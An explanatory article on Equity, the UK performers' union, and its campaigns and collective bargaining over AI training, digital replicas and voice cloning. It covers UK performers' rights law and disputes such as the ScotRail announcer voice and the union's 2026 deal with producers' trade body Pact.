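# Equity, the UK performers' union, and its campaigns on AI likeness

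## Equity and the gap in UK performers' rights

Equity is the British trade union for actors and other performance workers, including dancers, singers, voice artists, stunt performers, stage managers and theatre directors. Since April 2022 it has campaigned on artificial intelligence under the slogan "Stop AI Stealing the Show". The campaign covers the use of recorded performances to train AI systems and the creation of digital replicas, which are computer-made imitations of an identifiable person's voice, appearance or performance. Equity wants producers and AI companies to get performers' consent first and to pay them. UK law requires this in some cases but is unclear in others, and much of the union's work on AI, including advising members, bargaining with producers and lobbying ministers, responds to that uncertainty.

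A group of performers from London's West End theatres founded Equity in 1930. It absorbed the Variety Artistes' Federation in 1967, and until the 1980s it ran a closed shop, under which most acting jobs went only to people who held an Equity card. Legislation ended the closed shop, so the union now depends on performers choosing to join. It had 49,294 members on 31 December 2025, according to its *Annual Return for a Trade Union*. Paul W. Fleming became general secretary in 2020, and his second term runs until 2030, according to Arts Professional's *Paul W Fleming's second five-year term will run until 2030*. In *Equity's Paul W Fleming*, an interview published by PoliticsHome, he said of AI, "It cannot and should not be stopped. It should be regulated."

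The union's main instrument is the collective agreement, a contract with employers that sets minimum pay and conditions for everyone engaged under it. Equity's *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022), the report that opened the campaign, describes agreements with all the major audio-visual producers and broadcasters in the UK. Agreements can also require further payments when a recording is reused, for instance in cinemas, on a catch-up service or as a cast album. Some of that money comes directly from broadcasters and some through Equity Distribution Services, the union's own payment arm, which paid more than £59.1 million to tens of thousands of performers between late 2017 and March 2022. Equity and the voice studio OMUK also agreed minimum fees for video game voice artists in December 2021. In November 2026 the union secured what it called the first collective AI protections in UK film and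 television, as reported in C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026).

These later payments depend on somebody reusing a recording. A system that can generate new performances in an actor's voice lets a producer get more material without reusing a recording or booking the actor again. Where no contract covers this, a 1988 statute determines whether the actor has any say.

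### Recordings, copies and imitations

Part 2 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 sets out performers' rights. They are separate from the copyright in a sound recording, which belongs first to its producer. Part 2 defines a "performance" as a live one: acting, dance, mime, music, a variety act, or a reading of a literary work. Section 182 requires anyone who records a substantial part of a performance to have the performer's consent. Section 182A requires the same of anyone who copies such a recording, and further sections cover distributing the copies and putting them online. The rights generally last 50 years, or 70 for a released sound recording.

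All of these rights apply to recordings. None covers a performer's voice, face or manner as such, so a human mimic has never needed permission under the Act. An actor who objected to a sound-alike, as in Sim v Heinz, had to argue passing off, a claim against traders who mislead their customers. This gap did performers little harm as long as every imitation required a skilled mimic.

Mathilde Pavis, a legal scholar then at the University of Exeter, warned the UK Intellectual Property Office that AI had changed this. In *Artificial intelligence and performers' rights*, Pavis (2020) gives the example of a fiction film in which a synthetic Margaret Thatcher speaks new lines. The software extracts the markers of Thatcher's face, voice and bearing from recordings of her speeches, leaving out her particular words and gestures. It also takes an actress's speech and movements from footage of her,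 without her looks. It combines the two to generate a Thatcher who says and does what the actress did, and the film-maker blends this figure into the shot. The recordings of Thatcher need not appear in the film. The method does not always need a second performer either, because other signals can replace the actress.

Pavis considered separately whether the film-maker has made a "recording" of Thatcher or a "copy" of one. The first scenario is software that works from an actor performing live. Pavis doubted that anyone can record, in the sense of the Act, an event that did not happen. A literal reader of section 182 might well call the resulting film or sound file a recording, but the section requires a recording made "directly from the live performance", and the output shows a performance that never took place.

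The wording is more open to argument if the software works from existing recordings. Parliament did not define "copy" for performers' rights, and section 182A treats direct and indirect copies alike, so a lawyer could argue that a synthetic voice is an indirect copy of the recordings behind it. Pavis conceded this and called the Act unclear, but she rejected the argument because of the statute's structure. Part 1 gives authors control over reproduction of the work itself. Part 2 follows the same model but gives performers no equivalent control over the performance, and the legislative records indicate that lawmakers meant the protection to be narrower. A judge who treated imitation as copying would therefore be adding a right that Parliament had left out.

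Equity adopted this reasoning in 2022, along with the amendments that Pavis proposed. Pavis and Equity are not independent sources, since Pavis has also written a guide for performers with the union, according to the University of Reading's *Expert comment*. However, the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches much the same view. It considers it "unlikely" that a performer could rely on performers' rights against a new AI-generated performance, because the protected performance is not present in the output. This is an opinion, not a court ruling, but it carries some weight because the government has not committed itself to the new rights Equity wants.

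### One audiobook, copied and cloned

An actor who records an audiobook of a novel has rights in the recording, because reading a literary work counts as performing. Copying the files requires consent under section 182A, and selling the copies to the public requires consent as well. If someone does either without consent, the actor can sue, unless the contract transferred those rights to the producer, who may then be able to sue instead. The UK Government has anecdotal evidence that recording artists often sign these rights away.

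If someone loads the same files into a voice-cloning program and has it read a different novel, they probably copy the files, and section 182A covers even "transient" copies. Pavis accepted that gathering recordings in this way likely infringes, but she set the point aside because, in her view, a system can extract what it needs without copying anything. That seems doubtful, given how little it takes to make a transient copy. An actor who could prove the copying might have a good claim, but proving it is difficult because AI developers seldom disclose what they trained on. The copying may also have happened abroad, or an old contract may have permitted it.

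The second audiobook contains none of the original sound and none of the actor's readings. On the view that Pavis, Equity and the government share, the actor probably has no performers' right in it, no matter how many hours the program generates or how many listeners recognise the voice. The copyright in the first audiobook is little help either, because it protects that recording, and a replica infringes it only by reproducing a substantial part.

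### What other laws add

Passing off can help a well-known performer when a replica misleads customers and causes damage, but it offers little to an unknown voice artist and may fail if the seller labels the replica as AI-made. Data protection law governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people, including recorded voices. Performers can use a subject access request to find out what a company holds about them, but the law gives them no right to a fee and they have found it hard to enforce. Moral rights let performers claim credit and object to distortions of a performance that harm their reputation. However, performers can waive these rights, and a wholly new performance is not obviously a distortion of an old one.

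The UK Government gives a similar account of passing off, and adds that the courts have not yet tested it on an unauthorised digital replica. On data protection, it mostly relays responses to its consultation. Equity complained that the law "is not being properly enforced through the courts", and the British Equity Collecting Society, which represents audio-visual performers, wanted the data protection regulator to have adequate resources. In 2022, Equity objected that moral rights protect only the sound of an audio-visual performance, a limit the government's summary omits. Officials nevertheless concluded that existing protections fail to give most people "meaningful control of their image or voice".

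Most of the producers and technology companies that responded to the consultation thought existing law was sufficient if it was enforced. Pact, the trade body for most UK film and television producers, and its American counterpart, the Motion Picture Association, cautioned against new legislation. The Association feared that even a narrow law could discourage storytelling and parody. Better enforcement would help an actor whose audiobook was copied, but it would do less for one whose voice was cloned, who would have to rely on data protection law or their own fame.

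Equity's 2022 case overreaches in one place. Following Pavis, the union wrote that performers cannot make contracts to authorise synthetic versions of themselves until the law recognises a right to control those versions. But performers were already signing such contracts, as the union's own survey showed, and respondents to the government's consultation described AI clauses as increasingly common. The weakness of these contracts is that they do not bind anyone who hasn't signed them.

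### The 2022 launch and its survey

Equity announced the campaign on 21 April 2022 in a tweet that ForkLog (2022) reproduced. The accompanying report drew on 430 responses to a survey that ran from 30 November 2021 to 4 January 2022, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. The headcounts below are approximate and assume that every respondent answered each question.

| Finding | Share | Share of whom | People |
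|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen job listings involving AI | 36% | all respondents | 155 |
| Had done work involving AI | 18% | all respondents | 77 |
| Lacked a full understanding of their performers' rights before signing | 79% | those who had done AI work | 61 |
| Saw AI as a threat to jobs in the performing arts | 65% | all respondents | 280 |
| Wanted a law against AI reproduction of a performance without consent | 93% | all respondents | 400 |

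The 79 per cent figure describes about 61 of 77 respondents and is not a finding about performers in general. Even if the 77 had been a random sample of performers with AI experience, the margin of error would be roughly nine percentage points either way. They probably were not a random sample, because people choose whether to answer a union's questionnaire, and those who have had a bad experience with AI have more reason to do so. Audio artists, who were the most exposed to synthetic voices at the time, were far more worried than the rest, and 93 per cent of them saw a threat to jobs.

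BroadwayWorld's *Equity Launches Campaign Against AI* (2022) attributed the 93 per cent support for a new law to "Equity members", although the respondents amounted to less than one per cent of a membership then above 47,000. The question was whether performers would like more protection, so such high support is not very surprising.

The survey is better evidence that certain practices existed than of how common they were. One respondent had a 3D body scan for a large production and learned only after signing non-disclosure agreements that the company could reuse the scan in related media. Another took part in a voice synthesis recording without knowing what it was for. An AI company asked a third to audition with 30 minutes of narration in a variety of styles. Accounts like these gave Equity reason to campaign in early 2022, but they are weak evidence of how many performers face such terms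 today.

On 22 October, Equity (2026) published a survey of more than 2,100 members, including stage managers, designers and directors as well as performers. Of those surveyed, 91 per cent supported personality rights, a proposed legal right to control the use of one's voice and likeness. Among members whose voice or likeness had been digitally captured, only 13 per cent felt confident that the capture would be used in ways they would know about and be happy with. The questions differ from those asked in 2022, so the two surveys do not show a trend. As in 2022, members chose whether to respond, so the results may not represent the whole membership. Nearly half of the 2026 respondents (48 per cent) earned less than £10,000 a year on average from performance-related work, which makes it costly to turn down a job over an AI clause.

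## Helping members set terms and challenge misuse

Equity launched an AI toolkit in June 2023 to make it easier for actors to ask for different wording when a job offer includes an AI clause. Televisual reported that the union had seen a "huge" increase in members seeking advice and legal representation. Equity developed the toolkit with Pavis, according to the Morning Star.

According to British Theatre Guide, the toolkit contains a vision statement on the ethical use of AI, a template contract for performance cloning, a set of model clauses and a template take-down notice. "Performance cloning" is Equity's term for creating a synthetic performance with machine learning or similar technology. An actor willing to sell a digital replica of their voice would start from the template contract. An actor hired for an ordinary job, such as a radio play, would instead ask the producer to add the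 model clauses, which forbid cloning without consent.

### Terms to settle before recording

According to a summary by Lewis Silkin, a law firm that advises brands, Equity tells performers to find out how a client will use their voice or image and where the result will appear. It advises them to agree the scope of use and keep the right to further payment if the client goes beyond it. It also warns them about requests to work in an unusual way, such as recording over the phone, and "auditions" long enough to supply the material for a clone.

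Suppose a publisher asks a narrator to record 20 hours of speech so that it can build a replica of her voice. The contract needs to settle at least five things:

- **Purpose.** The narrator might allow the replica to read the publisher's travel guides and rule out advertising and politics. If the contract sets no limit, she may find her voice selling something she objects to.
- **Duration.** The licence needs an end date, and the contract should state what the publisher must delete when it arrives. Deleting the recordings alone would leave a finished replica in working order.
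- **Payment.** Liam Budd, Equity's official for recorded media, complained in 2023 that voice actors were getting one-off fees for voices that companies might use forever and on thousands of projects. A fee for each book would tie her income to the replica's use. Equity had no set rates for AI voice work when Budd wrote, so members could get only general guidance on an offer.
- **Reuse.** The publisher may want to license the replica to other companies. The narrator can forbid this, or require her approval and a share of the money.
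- **Training.** The same 20 hours could help to train a general speech system that sounds nothing like her but competes for her work. She can agree to the replica and refuse this.

In July 2021, the actor and model Dan Dewhirst received an offer to become one of the first avatars of Synthesia, a company whose customers write scripts for lifelike AI presenters to speak. He read a monologue in an east London studio while cameras captured his expressions and mannerisms. Equity (2025) recounted in its members' magazine that he received the contract only after the session and noticed that it lacked the usual exclusions for illegal, misleading or political use. Equity advised him not to accept the terms, but Synthesia would not change them, and he had to sign to receive his fee. His agent pointed to the booking confirmation, which ruled out illegal or unsavoury uses, and to the ethical codes in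 Synthesia's handbook. Dewhirst decided that this was enough and signed.

In 2023 a friend sent him a CNN report showing that his avatar had been used as a newsreader to spread what CNN called misinformation about Venezuela's economy. Pro-government figures had shared the material, and state television had broadcast it. The use of his avatar is well documented, but it is less certain that Synthesia broke a binding promise to him, because the assurances he relied on were outside the contract. The booking confirmation might count as part of the contract, but he does not appear to have tested this in court. Equity gave him legal advice, made representations to Synthesia and publicised the case. Its account does not mention compensation. John Barclay, the union's assistant general secretary, told members that legally "we can only take action if clauses are written into contracts".

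The toolkit did not exist in 2021, and it might not have changed the outcome. A template gives an actor better wording to ask for, but the company can still refuse and hire someone else. *AI human avatars* (2025), a University of Reading report, therefore recommends a ban on exploitative clauses that transfer rights in a person's likeness or data. This would protect performers who are in no position to negotiate. A collective agreement can offer similar protection, but the AI terms Equity won in November 2026 are for film and television, which is a different market from corporate avatar work like Dewhirst's.

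### The open letter on AI training

New clauses do little for actors whose recordings are already in an archive. AI developers want these archives for training, and the owners can sell access. In February 2025 Equity sent an open letter about this to the BBC, ITV, Disney, Pact, the audiobook company Audible and the video games trade body UKIE. Deadline's *UK Actors Union Threatens Court Action To BBC, ITV, Disney & Pact* (2025) quoted the letter at length.

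Equity argued that licensing a recording for AI training exploits it in a way nobody contemplated when the performer signed. It wanted past, current and future use to rest on informed consent, transparency and payment, and it threatened to go to court if companies breached performers' rights. It also reported "productive conversations" with companies that hire members specifically to create training material. These companies have to approach performers anyway, whereas a broadcaster with an archive may believe it already owns everything it needs.

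That belief may be correct where an actor signed away all their performers' rights, though the broadcaster would still have to comply with data protection law. Budd called what had been happening "industrial scale theft of our members' data", but Deadline did not identify any programme or recording that a recipient of the letter had misused.

In December 2025, Disney announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and a three-year agreement that allowed users of the video generator Sora to create material with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters. Disney said the agreement did not include performers' likenesses or voices. Equity responded that performers' rights must be central to any future licensing arrangement, according to BroadwayWorld's *Equity Responds To Disney's $1B OpenAI Deal, Calling For Stronger AI Protections* (2025).

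### Getting a replica taken down

If a performer finds a suspected replica online, the quickest step is usually to write to the website that hosts it. Equity provides a template take-down notice for cases of intellectual property infringement. In the notice, the performer identifies the material, states which right it infringes and asks the host to remove it. UK law generally protects a host from liability for what its users upload until it knows the material is unlawful. A clear notice can end that protection, which gives the host a reason to act quickly even if it does not want to judge the dispute.

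The notice works best when someone has uploaded the original recording or a clip from it. If the upload contains only new speech in an imitated voice, the performer may have no intellectual property right to cite, because performers' rights probably do not cover imitations. The host can then refuse to remove the upload, unless it breaks the host's own rules or another law. This is one reason Equity (2026) wants a personality right. Even a successful notice removes only that upload, and whoever made the replica can post it again elsewhere.

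### Asking a company what it holds

Performers often suspect that a company has used their voice but cannot prove it. A subject access request may help, because Article 15 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to know whether an organisation is processing their personal data, and to have a copy of it. The request is normally free and needs no special form. A voice actor might give their professional name, the dates of old recording sessions and a short sample of their voice. They could ask whether the company holds recordings of them and whether it has used these to train a model or build a replica.

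The company must normally reply within one month. It can take up to two months more if the request is complex or the performer has made several, and it can pause the deadline while waiting for necessary proof of identity. Besides the copy, it must explain why it is using the data, who has received or will receive it, and how long it expects to keep it. If the data did not come from the performer, the company must also say what it knows about the source, which could reveal a studio or data supplier the performer had not suspected.

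A company can refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". It can also withhold some material, such as confidential legal advice or information about other people, and may try to protect trade secrets. It only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. A performer who thinks a refusal is wrong can complain to the data protection regulator or ask a court to order a proper reply.

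The most useful reply would list the performer's recordings and give speech synthesis as the purpose. This would be written evidence of use, although the company could still argue that an old contract allowed it. A reply that the company holds nothing is much weaker evidence that it never used the recordings. Staff may have searched by name through files that contain no names, or the company may have deleted the recordings after training. It may also believe that a trained model contains no personal data, or it may have built its product on another firm's model, in which case the performer has asked the wrong company.

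In October 2025 Fleming said Equity planned to coordinate these requests on a large scale. The union was already helping individual members make them when production and technology companies did not adequately explain where their material came from. Most of the complaints it had received were about voices. Fleming pointed out that companies must legally respond, and hoped thousands of requests would be so burdensome that companies would prefer to disclose their sources and negotiate over payment.

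The regulator's guidance helps Equity's plan by telling organisations to consider each request in a bulk batch individually. But it also gives, as an example of an unfounded request, one that a person offers to withdraw in return for some benefit. If Equity offered to drop the requests in exchange for a deal, it could give companies grounds to refuse them. Performers who really want to know what a company holds about them would have a stronger case.

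Equity does not appear to have announced that the mass requests went out, or published any replies. The threat may have affected private negotiations, but there is no public evidence of that.

### Briony Monroe and Tilly Norwood

Fleming announced the plan during a dispute over Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer, or computer-generated character presented as an actor and not meant to copy any one real person. The production company Particle6 created the character through its AI talent studio, Xicoia, and it became widely known in September 2025. Briony Monroe, a Scottish actor and Equity member, believes her image contributed to it. Equity (2025) wrote on social media that people had inundated her with messages asking whether the character was her, and the union confirmed that it was supporting her.

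Particle6 denied the claim and said it had developed the character from scratch, without basing it on anyone. The messages show that people saw a resemblance, but not what caused it. A generated face can look like a stranger by coincidence, and once the character was famous, many young women would probably be told they looked like it. Better evidence would be a photograph of Monroe in Particle6's design files, or a record of someone entering her name or picture into an image generator.

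A subject access request to Particle6 could in principle turn up such material. It would be less likely to reveal whether another company's model was trained on photographs of Monroe. At least some of the character's recent pictures seem to come from such a model. The file name of one image on the official Tilly Norwood website includes "openart-gpt-image-2-edit", which suggests that someone edited it with an OpenAI image model through the OpenArt service. The file name doesn't show how Particle6 designed the face in 2025, but it does show that a performer might need to ask several companies.

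Monroe does not appear to have obtained any remedy, and her claim remains unproven. By September 2026 the character had a music video and merchandise, and a feature film called *Misaligned* was in development.

### Gayanne Potter and ScotRail's announcer

Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voiceover artist, made recordings in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish speech technology company, according to Claridge (2025), in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*. ReadSpeaker used her voice to create "Iona", a synthetic Scottish voice, and ScotRail introduced it for announcements on some trains in May 2025. Potter learned of this only after the voice was in service.

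The dispute is over what Potter agreed to. She says she understood the recordings were for accessibility and e-learning software. Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* described correspondence saying the recordings would not be sold, while ReadSpeaker maintained that there was a "very clear contract". Budd argued on her behalf that it was "extremely exploitative" to make digital replicas under contracts that predate generative AI or were not written for that purpose. No court has ruled on the dispute.

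Potter first asked ReadSpeaker to stop using her data and offered to repay her fee, which she called "minimal", if it would delete the recordings. STV News' *Actress says ScotRail's new AI announcer uses her voice data without permission* quotes a post in which she told followers that the company refused. ReadSpeaker says it had "comprehensively addressed" her concerns with her lawyer several times.

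Potter thought her legal options were limited because her contract predated modern voice cloning and the company was in Sweden. The company's location is less of an obstacle than it seems, because Sweden applies the EU's version of the GDPR, which contains similar rights of access and erasure to the UK's. Both versions can cover foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in their territory, as PwC's *Data Subject Access Requests* explains. The contract is a more serious problem because the right to erasure has exceptions, and a company that still has a lawful reason to use the data can often keep it.

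Political pressure achieved more. Scotland's First Minister, John Swinney, said in June 2025 that ScotRail was "fixing" the problem (Villegas, 2025, *Scotrail 'fixing' controversial use of AI voiceover, Swinney says*). In August, the government agency Transport Scotland said ScotRail intended to introduce another voice "as soon as practicable". The Scottish Government owns ScotRail, so ministers had a direct interest in ending the row. A performer whose voice appeared in a private company's product would have had less leverage.

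ScotRail introduced the replacement that December. It is another AI voice from ReadSpeaker, based on recordings of words, sounds and station names that ScotRail employee Vannessa Sloan made over 18 studio sessions. ScotRail planned to extend it during 2026 to the rest of the trains that used Iona. Potter had asked the company to employ a human announcer instead. There is no report that she received compensation or that ReadSpeaker deleted her data. Russell reports in *ScotRail has new AI announcer after 'stolen voice' row* that ReadSpeaker was still offering Iona for sale to other customers when the new announcer launched.

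## Negotiating AI terms with film and television producers

A collective agreement makes it harder for a producer to pass over a performer who asks for AI terms and hire someone who asks for less, because its minimum terms apply to whoever takes the job. Actors with strong agents can still negotiate better terms, but the agreement most helps performers who could never have got an AI clause changed on their own.

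UK law presumes that a collective agreement does not bind the union and the employers as a contract unless they state in writing that it does. Performers usually enforce the agreement's terms through their own contracts, which incorporate them. An actor whose contract restricts digital replicas can therefore sue for breach of contract without having to show that performers' rights cover imitations.

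Equity's main AI negotiation has been with Pact, the trade body for UK producers. The two bodies' agreements set minimum terms for actors, stunt performers, singers and dancers, and also apply to contracts used by streamers such as Netflix, Apple and Disney+. Paul Fleming, Equity's general secretary, said in December 2025 that 90 per cent of film and television was made under these agreements, and in January 2026 he gave the figure as 95 per cent of British productions.

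### Eighteen months of talks

Equity and Pact last settled these agreements in 2021, without any AI terms. Equity had submitted its demands for new ones by June 2024, and Entertainment Partners' *Equity and Pact Start Negotiations for New UK Artist Agreements* (2024) announced the start of formal talks that August. A year after Equity submitted its demands, Pact had still not made a counterproposal on AI, according to Televisual's *Actors call on Pact for AI protections*. Equity organised an open letter to Pact, and it had 1,472 signatures when the two sides met on 25 June 2025. Tamsin Greig, Emma D'Arcy and Nicola Walker signed it.

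Much of the argument was about digital scanning, which records a performer's face or body in enough detail to make a digital double. Tabahriti reported for Reuters that producers use the doubles for crowd scenes, stunts and making actors look younger. Fleming said performers were arriving on set and being told to get into the scanning booth and sign a rider, an addition to their contract, without talking to their agent or the union.

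Pact disputed the need for much of what Equity wanted. In C21Media's *Equity gives update on AI dispute with Pact*, it said that most productions do not scan their cast, and that those with special effects were doing so long before generative AI. It said producers tell cast members when and why they are scanning them, most commonly for editing, and follow the law on storing the scans. It also said it had offered AI terms consistent with those in other countries, while Equity wanted "future-facing protections" that went further. Producers worried about extra legal and administrative work while broadcasters were commissioning fewer programmes.

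Fleming replied that Pact could not really say how producers were using the data. He conceded that Pact was "probably right" that independent British productions did not yet use the technology widely. But American productions film in the UK under the same agreements, and he expected others to follow them. He also argued that if Equity waited three years, producers would call the technology a normal part of the job and ask why performers were objecting now.

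Fleming's argument is stronger, at least on timing. If few British productions scan anyone, a rule on scans will put little burden on most of them. Pact's worry about paperwork is more reasonable if the rules also cover routine editing and effects work, because a producer might then need repeated permission for changes that no viewer would notice.

### The December 2025 ballot

In December 2025 Equity asked members whether they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. This was an indicative ballot, which tests members' willingness to act but does not authorise industrial action. All members who had worked under a Pact agreement since 2021 could vote. During the ballot, Rumney (2025), in *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI*, told Pact's members that the negotiations had been "constructive" overall.

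Equity announced on 18 December that 99.6 per cent had voted yes, on a turnout of 75.1 per cent. InPublishing's *Equity announces indicative ballot results on AI protections for performers* put the number of eligible voters at 7,732, while Screen Daily's *Equity AI ballot* put it at 7,746. On either figure, about 5,800 people voted, and about 23 of them voted no. Roughly 75 per cent of eligible voters voted yes, so yes would have had a large majority even if every non-voter had voted no.

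The high turnout makes the December vote much better evidence of members' views than Equity's surveys. However, members risked nothing by voting yes, whereas an actor who refuses a scan on set could lose the job. Some of those 5,800 people would probably have changed their minds if they had faced that risk.

The vote gave no legal protection because Equity had not followed the procedure in the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. An employer can normally sue a union that persuades people to break their contracts, either for damages or for a court order to stop. The Act protects the union from such claims if it first holds a statutory ballot. If Equity had told actors in January to refuse scans that their contracts required, producers could have sued the union.

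Under the rules in force that December, Equity would have had to do the following:

1. Give the producers concerned at least seven days' notice of the ballot.
2. Post voting papers to the members it expected to call on, with an independent scrutineer overseeing the vote.
3. Ask specifically about the kind of action it planned. Refusing scans while continuing to work would count as action short of a strike.
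4. Get at least half of those entitled to vote to do so, and a majority of the votes cast.
5. Give the producers 14 days' notice before the action began. Parliament has since cut this to ten.

Equity would have passed the fourth step easily if it had repeated its December figures. The second step would have been harder, because the Act protects disputes between workers and their own employer, and many people who had worked on a Pact production since 2021 were not working for any producer by the time of the vote. Equity would probably have had to ballot the casts of particular productions, which are much smaller and change constantly. A lawful ballot would also have protected the union more than its members, since an actor who refuses a scan required by their contract is still breaching the contract.

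### From the January offer to the November deal

Equity gave Pact until 19 January 2026 to make a better offer. Pact sent new wording on AI late that day, and after a meeting on 20 January both sides agreed to keep talking. In BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026), Fleming credited the ballot with the improvement but said the offer did not cover everything Equity had asked for. He threatened a statutory ballot, aimed at upcoming productions, if Pact refused to go further.

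The timing supports Fleming's view that the ballot led Pact to change its position. Pact had made no proposal on AI for at least a year, then improved its offer within five weeks of the result. The extent of the change is harder to judge because neither side appears to have published the January wording.

Events in the United States then strengthened Equity's position. SAG-AFTRA, the US union for screen actors and broadcasters, won its first major AI terms from the Hollywood studios after a four-month strike in 2023. In December 2025 Fleming wanted protections that would "build on, not merely replicate" those terms. Equity sent a delegation to Los Angeles in April 2026, where it attended SAG-AFTRA's next round of negotiations and met producers who use the Pact agreements. On 4 June SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a new four-year contract with stronger AI terms, and Equity said its members would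 "accept no less than the global industry standard" (quoted in The Canary, *Equity congratulates SAG-AFTRA and says AI standards must become UK benchmark*, 2026).

SAG-AFTRA's new contract weakened Pact's argument that Equity was asking for more than performers had elsewhere. For instance, the US union had won no terms in 2023 on how studios store replicas, as its *Contract Bulletin A.I. Digital Replicas* acknowledged, but it had such terms by June 2026. Some of the same companies produce films in both the US and the UK.

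Fleming hoped in June that the negotiations were in their closing weeks, but they took another five months. On 16 November 2026 Equity put a deal to almost 8,000 members and recommended that they accept it. Voting closed at noon on 30 November. If members accepted the deal, it will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

Equity's public summary confirms that the deal protects performers' digital likenesses but gives few details. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, reports that a producer must get a performer's permission for each project in which it wants to use their replica, pay them for using it, and limit access to people with a legitimate business need. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) contrasts permission for a specific project with the "blanket consent"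 that the deal is meant to rule out.

Producers also may not use a replica during a strike "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use". This stops a producer from finishing a film with digital doubles of striking actors, but it does not cover uses that need no consent. The press reports do not give the detailed definitions that determine which uses are exempt.

The deal reportedly has no explicit protection against AI training, although Equity had asked for training to require performers' informed consent. A producer would have to ask an actor before using their replica in a new film, but the deal would not clearly stop the producer from supplying the actor's past performances to an AI developer. Equity is also pursuing this issue with the government.

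The main pay terms raise specified minimum fees over three years by 24.1 per cent for films with budgets above £50 million, 13.5 per cent for those between £30 million and £50 million, and 9 per cent for television. Members had to accept or reject the whole package, which also includes new rules on auditions, make-up and harassment. Even a large yes vote would therefore be weak evidence that they were satisfied with the AI terms.

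### The American and Welsh terms

Equity reached a smaller agreement in June 2026 with Teledwyr Annibynnol Cymru (TAC), the trade body for independent television producers in Wales. It covers programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. Producers may not digitally recreate or reuse a performer's voice, likeness or performance without prior informed consent and "appropriate contractual safeguards", according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*. Every member who voted supported the agreement.

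The table compares this agreement and the Pact deal with SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract. Entries that give the 2023 position come from the earlier contract, which SAG-AFTRA says the new one builds on.

| | Pact deal | SAG-AFTRA, 2026 | S4C agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs until | End of 2029, if accepted | 2030 | End of 2027 |
| Consent to replica use | For each project | Required, including for dubbing and "no-scan" replicas | Prior and informed |
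| Payment for replica use | Yes | Yes (2023) | Not reported |
| Security | Access only for legitimate business need | Protection from unauthorised access, use and copying | Not reported |
| Use during a strike | Banned where consent is required | Needs the performer's consent (2023) | Not reported |
| Synthetic performers | General priority for human performance | Must add "significant additional value" | Not reported |
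| AI training | No explicit protection | Not regulated (2023) | Not reported |

On consent and payment, the Pact deal seems to meet Equity's demand for no less than the global standard. Its strike clause may be stronger than the American one. SAG-AFTRA told members after the 2023 deal that a studio would need their consent to use a replica during a strike, whereas the Pact wording appears to forbid such use even with the performer's consent.

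The comparison is less clear for "no-scan" replicas, which a producer makes from existing footage or photographs without scanning the actor. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract explicitly protects performers against these, according to *AI and the creative industries*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin. The contract also requires consent before a producer uses a replica to dub a performance into another language. Reports of the Pact deal mention neither point. A general rule on replicas might cover both, depending on how the agreement defines a replica. No-scan replicas matter particularly to Equity because its threatened industrial action was a refusal to be scanned, which will lose some of its force as producers get better at working from ordinary footage.

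It is also unclear how Equity's deal treats synthetic performers such as Tilly Norwood. American producers must show that a synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value" before using it instead of a live actor or that actor's replica, and SAG-AFTRA can take disputes to arbitration. In exchange, the union cannot strike over AI until 2030, RedShark News (2026) reported. Equity says its own deal ensures that human performance is "valued and prioritised", which could mean a similar test or only a statement of principle.

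The Pact deal falls short of what Equity asked for, but its lack of training terms does not necessarily put it below the American standard. The 2023 contract did not regulate training data either, as Production Guild's *SAG-AFTRA strike 2023 summary of agreed terms* noted, and Equity's list of the 2026 improvements does not mention it. The published terms are consistent with a deal about as good as SAG-AFTRA's on replicas and possibly weaker on synthetic performers. They do not support Fleming's description of the result as "the best AI provisions in the business".

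Equity's claim to a first in "UK film and television", as C21Media reported it, is wrong as worded, because the union's members had approved AI protections for programmes on S4C, a UK television broadcaster, five months earlier. At the time, Equity called that agreement one of the first of its kind in Britain. The Pact deal could still be the first to cover film, and it would reach far more performers than the S4C agreement.

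### An actor's replica in a spin-off

Suppose a producer scans an actor in 2027 for a fantasy series so that its effects team can show her falling from a castle wall. Two years later, the producer makes a spin-off about another character and wants to use her replica in a flashback. Without a collective agreement, her rights would depend mostly on the contract rider she signed on the day of the scan. If the rider allowed the producer to use her likeness in any future production, she would probably have no say in the flashback and might not be paid for it.

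Under the reported Pact terms, her consent to the first series does not cover the spin-off. The producer has to ask her again and pay her if she agrees. She also has more bargaining power than in 2027, when the producer could have cast someone else, because viewers now know her face and another actor would spoil the flashback. A stunt performer or dancer whom viewers would not recognise gains less from being asked again, since the producer can scan a different person.

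If she refuses, the producer can recast the part or cut the scene. It might also use a clip from the original series, which has its own payment rules as reuse of a recording. If she agrees but Equity then calls a strike, the producer cannot use her replica until the strike ends. This could easily matter in late 2029, when the agreement is due to expire and the two sides will be negotiating its replacement.

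A producer who already has a spin-off planned in 2027 could ask a performer to consent to both projects before she gets the part. The ban on blanket consent may not prevent this, because the request names a specific project. SAG-AFTRA told its members after its 2023 deal that a producer could refuse to hire someone who would not agree to a replica, and nothing in the reported Pact terms stops a British producer from doing the same. It is also unclear from the press reports whether a second series of the same show counts as a new project, what the minimum fee for using a replica is, and whether the rules cover scans from before 2027.

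Another company might also buy the rights to the story and make the spin-off. If that company works under the Pact agreements, it should need her consent too. Otherwise, she would have to rely on any conditions the first producer attached when it handed over the scan. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract includes protection when a replica is transferred, but reports of the Pact deal mention only limits on access.

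The producer could also train a system on scans and footage of her and hundreds of other actors, then use it to generate new faces for the spin-off's crowd scenes. None of the faces would be recognisably hers, so the rules on replicas would probably not apply. She would have to rely instead on her contract, data protection law and any performers' rights she had not signed away.

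## Lobbying on AI training and a right over voice and likeness

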